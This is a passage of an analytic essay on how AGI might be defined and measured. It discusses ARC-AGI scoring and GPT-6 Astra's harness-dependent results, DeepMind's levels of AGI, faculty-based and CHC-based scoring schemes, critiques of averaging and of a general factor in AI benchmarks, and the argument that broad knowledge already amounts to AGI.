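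His first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. A test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and has to work out the rule without being told it, then apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the "before" grids might contain green outlines, some closed and some with gaps, and in the "after" grids every closed outline is filled with yellow. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs several steps of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third test.

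ARC-AGI-3 replaced puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. In the game tu93, for example, the player moves through something like a maze and must deal with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

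To set a human baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play each game once, without practice. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

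The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. For one level, if h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the system took:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

The baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If there are two middle values, ARC Prize uses the higher one. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, its score for the level is (10/100)², or 1%. A ratio of baseline to system actions above 1.15 counts as 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the total. Later levels weigh more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the game's score and the fifth for 5/15. A system's score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it has completed. Its final result is the average of its scores over all games.

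The squaring heavily penalizes wasted actions. A system that matches people on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%, while one that finishes all five but needs twice as many actions as people scores only 25%. This makes sense if an intelligent system should use experience sparingly, though it seems odd for a test of whether a system can master a game.

However, only actions in the game count as experience. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, and neither that reasoning nor what it learned in training counts. ARC Prize relies on the games being new to make that earlier learning irrelevant, so the test is less valid the more the games resemble what a model saw in training.

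### The scores up to the summer of 2026

For years, progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow. In 2020 the winner of the first public competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 contest the best result rose from 33% to 55.5%, though *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) notes that basic brute-force search could already have reached 49% in 2020. Language models that answered without first working through a problem did poorly even as they got larger. In December 2024 ARC Prize announced a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

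AI systems took less time to make progress on ARC-AGI-2. By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. A system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%, at about $30 a task.

By then ARC Prize suspected that some of this skill came from training on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, though nobody had told it about ARC or its colours. Its training data had presumably contained many such puzzles. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't solve this problem. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, until little in the secret set is new to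 it.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore published only 25 games and kept back 110 others, which were harder and different in kind. When it launched the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%. These models already had knowledge of nearly every field but could do almost nothing in games that ordinary people finished in minutes. At the time, this was very good evidence for Chollet's distinction between knowing and learning.

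In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, four times the previous record. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI got 38.3% by changing two settings. In the official test, the software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. OpenAI kept that reasoning and had the software summarise older material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI made its case for these settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It claims its scores tripled, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

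### GPT-6 Astra's two results

ARC Prize published its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It used the semi-private set, 55 games on which ARC Prize tests outside models without giving copies to the models' developers. As in July, the result depended heavily on the harness.

Astra's best score was 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098, in the Standard harness, where it keeps only its own notes. Its best score was 99.9%, at a cost of $18,817, in the fuller harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. This harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to keep their hidden reasoning and condense long histories.

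ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's performance depended more on the harness than on reasoning effort. It did far better in the Provider Adapter with effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Keeping its earlier work also meant Astra didn't have to repeat it. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times as fast in the Provider Adapter.

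These results show great progress even without the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score. Chollet gave Astra's Standard score as 66% in a post, but ARC Prize's published table has 62.7%.

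Astra also needed less experience than people did. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That baseline represents the typical player among those who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. It now finds that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

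Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. For each game, it invented a compact notation to record where objects were, which rules it had found and what it planned to do next. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. Keeping such notes looks much more like building a model of an unfamiliar world than recalling an answer.

People are still far cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Neither Chollet's formula nor the benchmark's score includes computing costs, so the difference doesn't count against Astra by either measure. Someone who takes "as efficiently as a human" to include money or energy would count it against Astra.

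At the end of October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two results. OpenAI has moved on to a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi calls it the latest frontier model and considers it intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness. The September scores may not apply to it.

### Is it fair to let a model keep its reasoning?

The main argument for the Provider Adapter is that a model which loses its reasoning after every move is like a person with amnesia who has to rely on notes. It could fail a game for reasons that have little to do with learning.

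Chollet broadly accepts it. In July he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that a company offers to every customer and didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3, if the company reports the settings and the cost. The Provider Adapter seems to meet this standard, since TNW notes that any developer can use the same features.

ARC Prize's earlier experiments show why the distinction matters. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed using a few of the public games. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers' ideas evidently helped with the first game but not the second. By contrast, the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score to nearly 100% across 55 games that OpenAI's engineers hadn't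 seen, so that harness is unlikely to have supplied the solutions.

There are still good reasons to keep the Standard harness. If every company uses its own settings, it is hard to tell whether one model is better or just has better software around it, a problem Chollet acknowledges. The retained reasoning is also hidden, so ARC Prize can't check what Astra carried forward. Deciding what to write down is also a useful ability, which people need for any project too long to hold in their heads.

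The Provider Adapter is the fairer test of the narrower question of whether Astra can learn a new game as efficiently as a person. It gives the model no information about the game beyond what it already had, and human players could use their own memories. The 62.7% result is better evidence of how Astra compares with other models and how well it manages with notes alone. Neither result shows that Astra would still know a game a week later. That would require continual learning, which is lasting learning after training has ended.

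ARC Prize has also changed its position. In the spring, the *ARC-AGI-3* report said that official scores would not use a harness, because future AGI systems wouldn't need task-specific help from outside. It also predicted that the companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their own products, as they had with step-by-step reasoning. The foundation now publishes results from both harnesses, labeled separately.

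### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

Astra met the goal ARC Prize had set for ARC-AGI-3, which was to match human efficiency in games new to the system. The foundation said so but declined to call the model AGI. Chollet and Knoop reviewed its statement before publication, and Knoop wrote separately that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

ARC Prize had warned at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, but the benchmark tests only one narrow class of skills. The games are small, they respond to the same action in the same way every time, and each has a fixed goal. A new employee has to deal with colleagues who react unpredictably and aims that nobody has fully worked out. Learning the 55 games is good evidence that a system could learn another game of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it could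 learn to run a kitchen or negotiate a contract.

The games may also be less new to Astra than they were to the models that failed in March. Developers can generate practice games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, just as they could generate grid puzzles, and a high score alone doesn't rule out that Astra trained on such games. In Chollet's terms, we know how much experience Astra needed within each game but not how much it already had. The same is true of the human players, many of whom had presumably played video games before, though far fewer than a model could train on.

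Even so, the result weakens one argument against current systems. In 2025 ARC Prize wrote that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, was tied to what a model knew, and that AI could reliably automate tasks only if the model had enough knowledge of the field and could check its answers. Astra worked out the rules and goals of games that ARC Prize had designed to make knowledge useless. Unless it had trained on very similar games, it showed the kind of learning that Chollet said skill alone couldn't establish. His objection to counting knowledge as intelligence still holds, but we can no longer assume that a model with broad knowledge must be a poor learner.

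ARC Prize has now responded to progress on two tests by building a harder one. Some will see its caution as changing the standard for AGI as systems improve, but Chollet gave a stopping rule in advance. In December 2024, he wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. Under this rule, a single task that most people find easy and Astra can't learn would show that Astra isn't AGI.

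ARC Prize may struggle to keep to that rule. It is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself, and most people would fail those too. If the next benchmark is hard for ordinary people, a low score won't show that a system learns less well than a person.

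## Can AGI be scored against the range of human mental abilities?

People can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, but they also remember what they did last week and notice when a problem is beyond them. A system could beat them at new games while failing at the other two. Definitions that score each ability separately are meant to reveal such gaps. Such a definition must specify which abilities to include, which people to compare the system with, and whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. These choices largely determine how much broad knowledge counts towards AGI.

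### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a grid. The team worked at Google DeepMind and included Shane Legg. The grid has one column for narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and another for general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its rows are six levels of performance:

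- Level 0, No AI: ordinary software such as a calculator.
- Level 1, Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than every human.

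Narrow systems reached the top rows long ago. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid with Deep Blue at Level 4 and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at Level 5. In the general column, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals of September 2023 at Level 1, "Emerging AGI". Those models already wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were still at the Emerging level in mathematics and factual accuracy, and a system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks. A revision of September 2025 renamed Level 4 but kept the 2023 placements, so the grid doesn't show where GPT-6 Astra belongs.

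The grid does show that people who disagree about AGI often mean different levels of it. Morris and colleagues match the claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI to Level 1, Legg's own definition to Level 2 and OpenAI's charter to Level 4. A system could therefore be AGI for one person and three levels short of it for another, even if they agreed on every test result.

Level 2 is also much harder to reach than the word "competent" suggests. The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's contracts are compared with those of lawyers and its readings of X-rays with those of radiologists. Probably no human would qualify as a Competent AGI, since meeting this standard on most cognitive tasks would mean being a passable lawyer, radiologist, translator and programmer all at once.

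Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks to future work, so "most" is as vague here as it is in OpenAI's charter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, rates the levels highly for treating generality explicitly but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. It also points out that there is no established procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks. That leaves a good deal of discretion to a company that builds the systems being graded.

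*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports another criticism, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the two columns of the DeepMind grid make generality a yes-or-no property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades generality in several steps. The criticism is fair when applied to the grid. A system that is competent at 51% of tasks and hopeless at the rest gets the same rating as one that is competent at all of them, while a system that is competent at 49% drops a level. But Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given threshold, which is a matter of degree. They could have reported that range as a number only if there were an agreed list of tasks to count.

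### The 2026 cognitive framework

Legg, Morris and Allan Dafoe, all from the original team, later worked with a larger group on *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

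Knowledge of the world falls under memory, one of the ten faculties, along with memory for events, skills and intentions, such as remembering to buy milk when you get to the shop. On this scheme, a system that had absorbed everything ever written would have mastered only part of one faculty.

Evaluators would give the system a wide set of private tests for each faculty, then give the same tests, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The system's score for a faculty is the percentage of that sample it outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score.

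This comparison group is much weaker than Morris and colleagues' skilled adults. The typical secondary-school graduate knows very little law, for example, so a system needs very little legal knowledge to match them. The framework is demanding because it covers all ten faculties together. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median in even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses, and that lagging behind people in any faculty would show that it can't match the generality of human intelligence.

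Most people would also fail a test that required them to score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) would pass. The real share is higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but it is surely a minority. Burnell and colleagues don't name a profile that would count as AGI. Requiring above-median scores on every faculty would set the standard at an unusually well-rounded person rather than an average one.

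So far the framework is a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems and say that existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In the company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build the missing tests.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

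Psychologists have been dividing up human intelligence for more than a century, mostly by looking at which test scores correlate. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a single underlying variable, the g factor, to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on very different ones.

Later researchers used factor analysis to look for finer structure. Suppose a thousand people take twenty tests. The researcher calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates, then looks for a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that would produce roughly the same correlations. If vocabulary, history and geography scores correlate more strongly than g alone would predict, they probably share a factor of their own.

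Raymond Cattell's best-known distinction, between crystallized and fluid ability, came from this kind of work. Crystallized ability is acquired knowledge, such as what a word means or how to do long division. Fluid ability is reasoning about problems where acquired knowledge is little help, such as finding the rule behind a series of unfamiliar shapes. John Horn extended the list of abilities, and John Carroll's 1993 survey of decades of factor-analytic studies arranged the abilities in three layers. The top layer is g, the middle layer is broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, and the bottom layer is dozens of narrow ones. The combined scheme is called Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and the designers of most major intelligence tests now follow it.

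Crystallized and fluid ability are distinct but correlated in people, partly because people need to reason in order to learn. That is why a vocabulary test is a fairly good guide to a stranger's intelligence. It is a much less reliable guide to a language model's intelligence, because the model gets its vocabulary from its training text.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns the theory into a scoring system. Its 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind them. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". It lists ten abilities, weights them equally and adds up the results, so that 100% means AGI.

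The table gives their scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. Each ability is worth 10 points.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, inferring what others believe | 0 | 7 |
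| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
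| Total | | 27 | 57 |

General knowledge is worth 10 of the 100 points, so a system with perfect general knowledge and no other abilities would score 10%. GPT-5 gets 9 of those 10 points, losing one on popular culture and current affairs. It scores 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall, but only 1 of those points comes from general knowledge, because GPT-4 already had most of it. The largest gains were in reasoning, mathematics and hearing.

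GPT-5 scores 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the abilities that benefit most from a huge collection of text. It scores 28 of the 70 points for the other seven abilities. People who judge it by asking questions about many fields are mostly testing its strongest abilities.

The zero for memory storage comes from tasks that are easy for people. An evaluator might ask the system to summarize the end of a novel draft that the user shared the day before, or to name someone it met then. Hendrycks and colleagues found no appreciable ability of this kind in either model and call this lack perhaps the most significant bottleneck. There is a separate dispute over whether written notes or a very long input can substitute for such memory.

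GPT-5 also got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One sample question asks for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that there was no such campaign. GPT-5 got nearly full marks for knowledge, so a definition of AGI that rewards broad knowledge should probably take both scores into account.

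Hendrycks and colleagues say that a perfect score stands for someone who has mastered every tested area. That goes well beyond having a degree, so an actual well-educated adult would not necessarily score 100%. GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it outperforms 57% of adults, or that developers have done 57% of the work. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing efforts, among which they cite this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without those, nobody knows how far below 100% a typical graduate would score.

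The grading leaves room for judgement too. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and they expect different people to arrive at different scores. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it also means that small differences between totals matter little. They acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice as well. If the three text-heavy abilities made up half of the total and the other seven the rest, GPT-5 would score about 68%.

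In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score belongs to a model, GPT-5, that is now several generations old. Later systems seem able to earn some of the points it missed. One point is for adaptation, which the paper illustrates with a card-sorting test where the player has to infer the rule from an examiner who says only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 didn't get that point, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that Astra would. The ARC-AGI-3 games were the main evidence in September that a model could learn something new, but they would affect only a few points out of 100 on this scale.

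### Does the average hide a missing ability?

An average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that, under their own scoring, a system with a total of 90% and zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the average is the wrong summary, because abilities depend on one another and the weakest can hold back the rest. He replaces it with a family of averages, the generalised means. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ the formula is:

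M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

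As percentages, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57, but their geometric mean is 0 because one of the scores is 0. A system that scored 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth would also have a geometric mean of 0.

Fourati avoids this collapse by replacing any score below 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁶. The effect of this floor depends on the scale, and he uses two. His main formula takes scores from 0 to 100, so the floor is a millionth of a percentage point and GPT-5's geometric mean is about 10%. His appendix converts scores to a range from 0 to 1, which raises the floor to a ten-thousandth of a percentage point and the mean to about 15%. His published figure of 16% fits the second scale. He also gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58% instead of 57%, and one extra point in the total would account for the rest of the difference.

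Using a ten-thousandth of a point instead of a millionth raises the score by half, though no test could detect the difference. The published 16% therefore shows only that one of GPT-5's scores is zero.

Fourati's preferred measure, the average of M(p) over every p from −1 to 1, is less sensitive to the choice of floor. He reports 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. With the ten scores above, GPT-5 gets about 23.3% with the larger floor and 22.5% with the smaller one. The range of p affects the result far more. GPT-5's M(p) is close to zero for nearly every negative p, so averaging from 0 to 1 instead would raise its score to about 45%.

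He supports the 24% by noting that it is close to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 18% for the Pro version and 10% for another setting. This is weak evidence because the two percentages measure different things. A developer could raise the puzzle score a great deal without improving a model's memory.

Averages that penalize zeros also exaggerate tiny improvements in the lowest scores. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 1, its arithmetic mean would go from 57 to 57.1, but its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 39. A model that could retain one fact in a hundred would hardly be a different kind of system. Fourati simulates a larger change, from 0 to 30, and takes the big gain in his measure as a sign that modest work on the weakest ability is worthwhile. The gain could equally mean that the measure is too sensitive near zero.

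These averages also depend on how psychologists divide mental abilities. Older versions of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on the combined ability, with no zeros and a geometric mean of about 54. Applying the geometric mean within each ability, as Fourati does, lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70 to 19 or even 5, depending on the weights, because of the single missing point for adaptation.

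Fourati's objection to the simple average is still right. Someone who wants to know whether a system can do what people do needs to know about the zero, which is not visible in either the 57% or the 24% score. Fourati grants that no single number can capture general intelligence. A rule requiring an agreed minimum score on each of the ten abilities would express his idea more directly. GPT-5 fails any such rule with a minimum above zero, whatever exponent is used to average the scores.

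### Is there a general factor in AI systems?

In psychology, "general intelligence" usually refers to the correlation between abilities, not to how many of them someone has. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asks whether AI systems have anything similar. He treats 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

Krakauer measures the common factor with principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. In people, it typically accounts for 40–60% of that variation. Krakauer had complete results for 19 models on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation between the models.

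Much of the correlation between scores arises because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the common factor's share of the variance fell to 77%. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and their developers all work to improve the same well-known scores. Krakauer cites an earlier analysis of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found a common factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They concluded that it was closer to achievement than to intelligence, since it resembled crystallized ability and they saw little evidence of fluid ability.

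The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain than the rise. On a set of four benchmarks, the common factor's share of the variation in scores peaked at 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It dropped to 64% for those released after September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. He suggests that AI abilities are becoming more specialised. But the 64% rests on only four models, and in a sample that small the share would be at least a third even if the scores were unrelated. When he added models to the sample one at a time, the share never went below 90%. Krakauer calls his results provisional.

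After Krakauer removes the common factor, scores in competition mathematics and advanced science still correlate positively, as do scores in school mathematics and programming, while most correlations between the two groups turn negative. He takes this as evidence of specialisation hidden under the general factor, but the method itself produces part of the pattern. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, removing it makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25, whatever the models are like. Krakauer's average is −0.24. The two clusters may be real, but the overall shift to negative values is not evidence for them.

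A strong common factor is compatible with GPT-5's uneven profile, because the factor describes how scores vary between models, not how one model's abilities differ from each other. If every model improves at mathematics and science together, those two scores correlate closely across models. But if every model scores zero for storing new memories, that score doesn't vary, so it can't correlate with anything, and a factor analysis would miss it completely. A person with a high g is unlikely to lack a basic ability completely, but AI systems can have a high common factor even if they all completely lack the same one.

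### Do human tests measure the same abilities in machines?

Psychologists accept a test of reasoning only after checking, in humans, that scores predict other things that depend on reasoning. Burnell and colleagues list construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, among the main sources of uncertainty in scoring an AI system. Test questions that appear in the training data are one threat to it, as Mitchell argued about bar exams. But even a test that is entirely new to a model could measure something other than the intended ability.

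In one standard test of working memory, a person hears a list of digits and repeats it. The score is informative because people can hold only a few items in mind, and those who can hold more tend to do better at reasoning. A language model has the whole list in its input and can copy it out, so a perfect score would be little evidence of how well it keeps track of a complicated argument.

Reading differs too, since people take in text through their eyes or fingers, while a language model receives it as tokens. Burnell and colleagues note that this makes reading easier, because the model doesn't have to pick out letters and words in an image, but also harder, because models have had trouble with spelling. A child's low spelling score might point to a general difficulty with reading, but Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low score partly to the way the model takes in text.

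Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of their ten abilities and give it the same weight as general knowledge. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list of faculties because a system's speed depends on its hardware and network connection as well as its thinking. Quick responses in people may reflect something about how their brains work, but a company can make a model respond faster by running it on better chips, which would raise the model's score even though it had learned nothing.

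Defenders of these tests can appeal to the first principle on Morris and colleagues' list, that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do and not how it does it. On this view, a model that repeats the digits correctly has done the task. This reply works for tasks that people value in themselves, such as translating a letter or finding an error in a proof. But repeating lists of digits has little value in itself. Psychologists use the task because, in people, it predicts performance on other tasks, and that prediction depends on how people repeat the digits.

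Researchers could investigate this directly by giving the same large set of tests to many people and many models, then comparing the patterns of correlation. If working-memory scores predicted reasoning scores equally well in both groups, that would be some reason to think the tests measured the same abilities in both. Existing results give slight reason to doubt that they do, since the common factor in AI benchmarks is larger than the one in human tests. However, Krakauer's models and the people in psychological studies took different tests, so his comparison can't settle the matter.

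Until someone runs such a study, low scores on these profiles are easier to interpret than high ones. If a system can't recall yesterday's conversation, it lacks something nearly every adult has, however psychologists classify the ability. But a high score on a test that predicts wider competence in people may not predict it in a machine.

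## What is the case that broad knowledge already makes current systems AGI?

Scoring abilities one by one shows where a system is weak. Some researchers think this misses the most important fact about current language models, which is that you can ask them to do almost anything and usually get a decent attempt. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. General intelligence is a matter of breadth.
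2. Current models can handle an open-ended range of topics and tasks, although nobody trained them for each one.
3. No individual human matches that range, and we count humans as generally intelligent.
4. So current models are generally intelligent, which makes them AGI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023), the best-known version of this case, claimed that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig knew that these models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but compared them to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable machine from 1945 that we now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Marcus (2023) replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He put the claim in a long line of premature ones, going back to Marvin Minsky's apparent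 belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer.

### Sparks of AGI

Earlier in 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research had made a more cautious claim in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, after testing an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. Because GPT-4's training data might have included any standard benchmark, they made up odd tasks that combined several fields. They asked for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, with every line rhyming, and for a unicorn drawn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 did all of these reasonably well, though it was poor at tasks that required planning ahead and made mistakes in arithmetic. Bubeck and colleagues concluded that one could reasonably view it as an early and incomplete version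 of AGI.

Critics objected that outsiders couldn't check this. OpenAI released a different version of the model and didn't disclose the training data, so other researchers couldn't repeat the tests or find out whether the tasks were new. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was informal and partly subjective. We also can't tell how often the model would fail at similar tasks from a single success on a hand-picked one.

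Morris and colleagues distinguish people who see "sparks" of AGI in language models from those who say the models are AGI. The breadth argument is meant to establish the second, stronger claim, so it needs more than a collection of impressive examples.

### Is breadth enough?

The novelist Robin Sloan defended the idea in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes: "The key word in Artificial General Intelligence is General." Landmark systems such as AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, each had one purpose. Language models also had one purpose, predicting text, but they turned out to be useful for a vast number of others.

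Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider a system narrow, even if it can do many tasks, if its engineers had to foresee each task and collect data for it. A general system can also do tasks its designers never thought of. This criterion is better than counting tasks, because the count depends on how we divide them up. For example, a model that translates between any two of 50 languages can do one task, or 2,450 if we count each direction separately.

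But if breadth alone were enough, early language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 might count as AGI. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives GPT-2 as a possible example of a general but weak system. Most defenders of the argument therefore also require a minimum level of performance. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that models perform "competently" at nearly any information task that people can do, as long as the task can be posed and answered in ordinary language and the result can be measured. The argument then depends on what counts as competent, and broad knowledge doesn't settle that.

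The comparison with ENIAC has a similar problem. ENIAC could follow instructions, repeat them and choose between them, so given enough time and memory it could in principle run any program a modern laptop can. But more time would not let a 2023 language model do everything a 2026 model can. Being able to run any program also doesn't make a machine competent, because someone still has to find the program that does. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubts that Alan Turing would have applied his idea of universality in computation to intelligence.

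### Tasks nobody trained the models for

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list five ways in which models are general: the topics they cover, the tasks they do, the kinds of input they take (such as text and images), the languages they use, and their ability to follow new instructions. Their argument relies most on the last of these, in-context learning. A user can describe a new task or show a model a few examples, and the model attempts it without any change to its weights. Their example is a made-up word, "equiantonyms", for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, which a model can try to list even if it has never seen the word.

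Agüera y Arcas told MIT's Poggio Lab that he first saw this in 2021 in LaMDA, a Google language model. It was very weak by today's standards, but it could write a short working function that wasn't in its training data and apply a concept he had just defined. He decided the rest was a matter of scale and adjustment.

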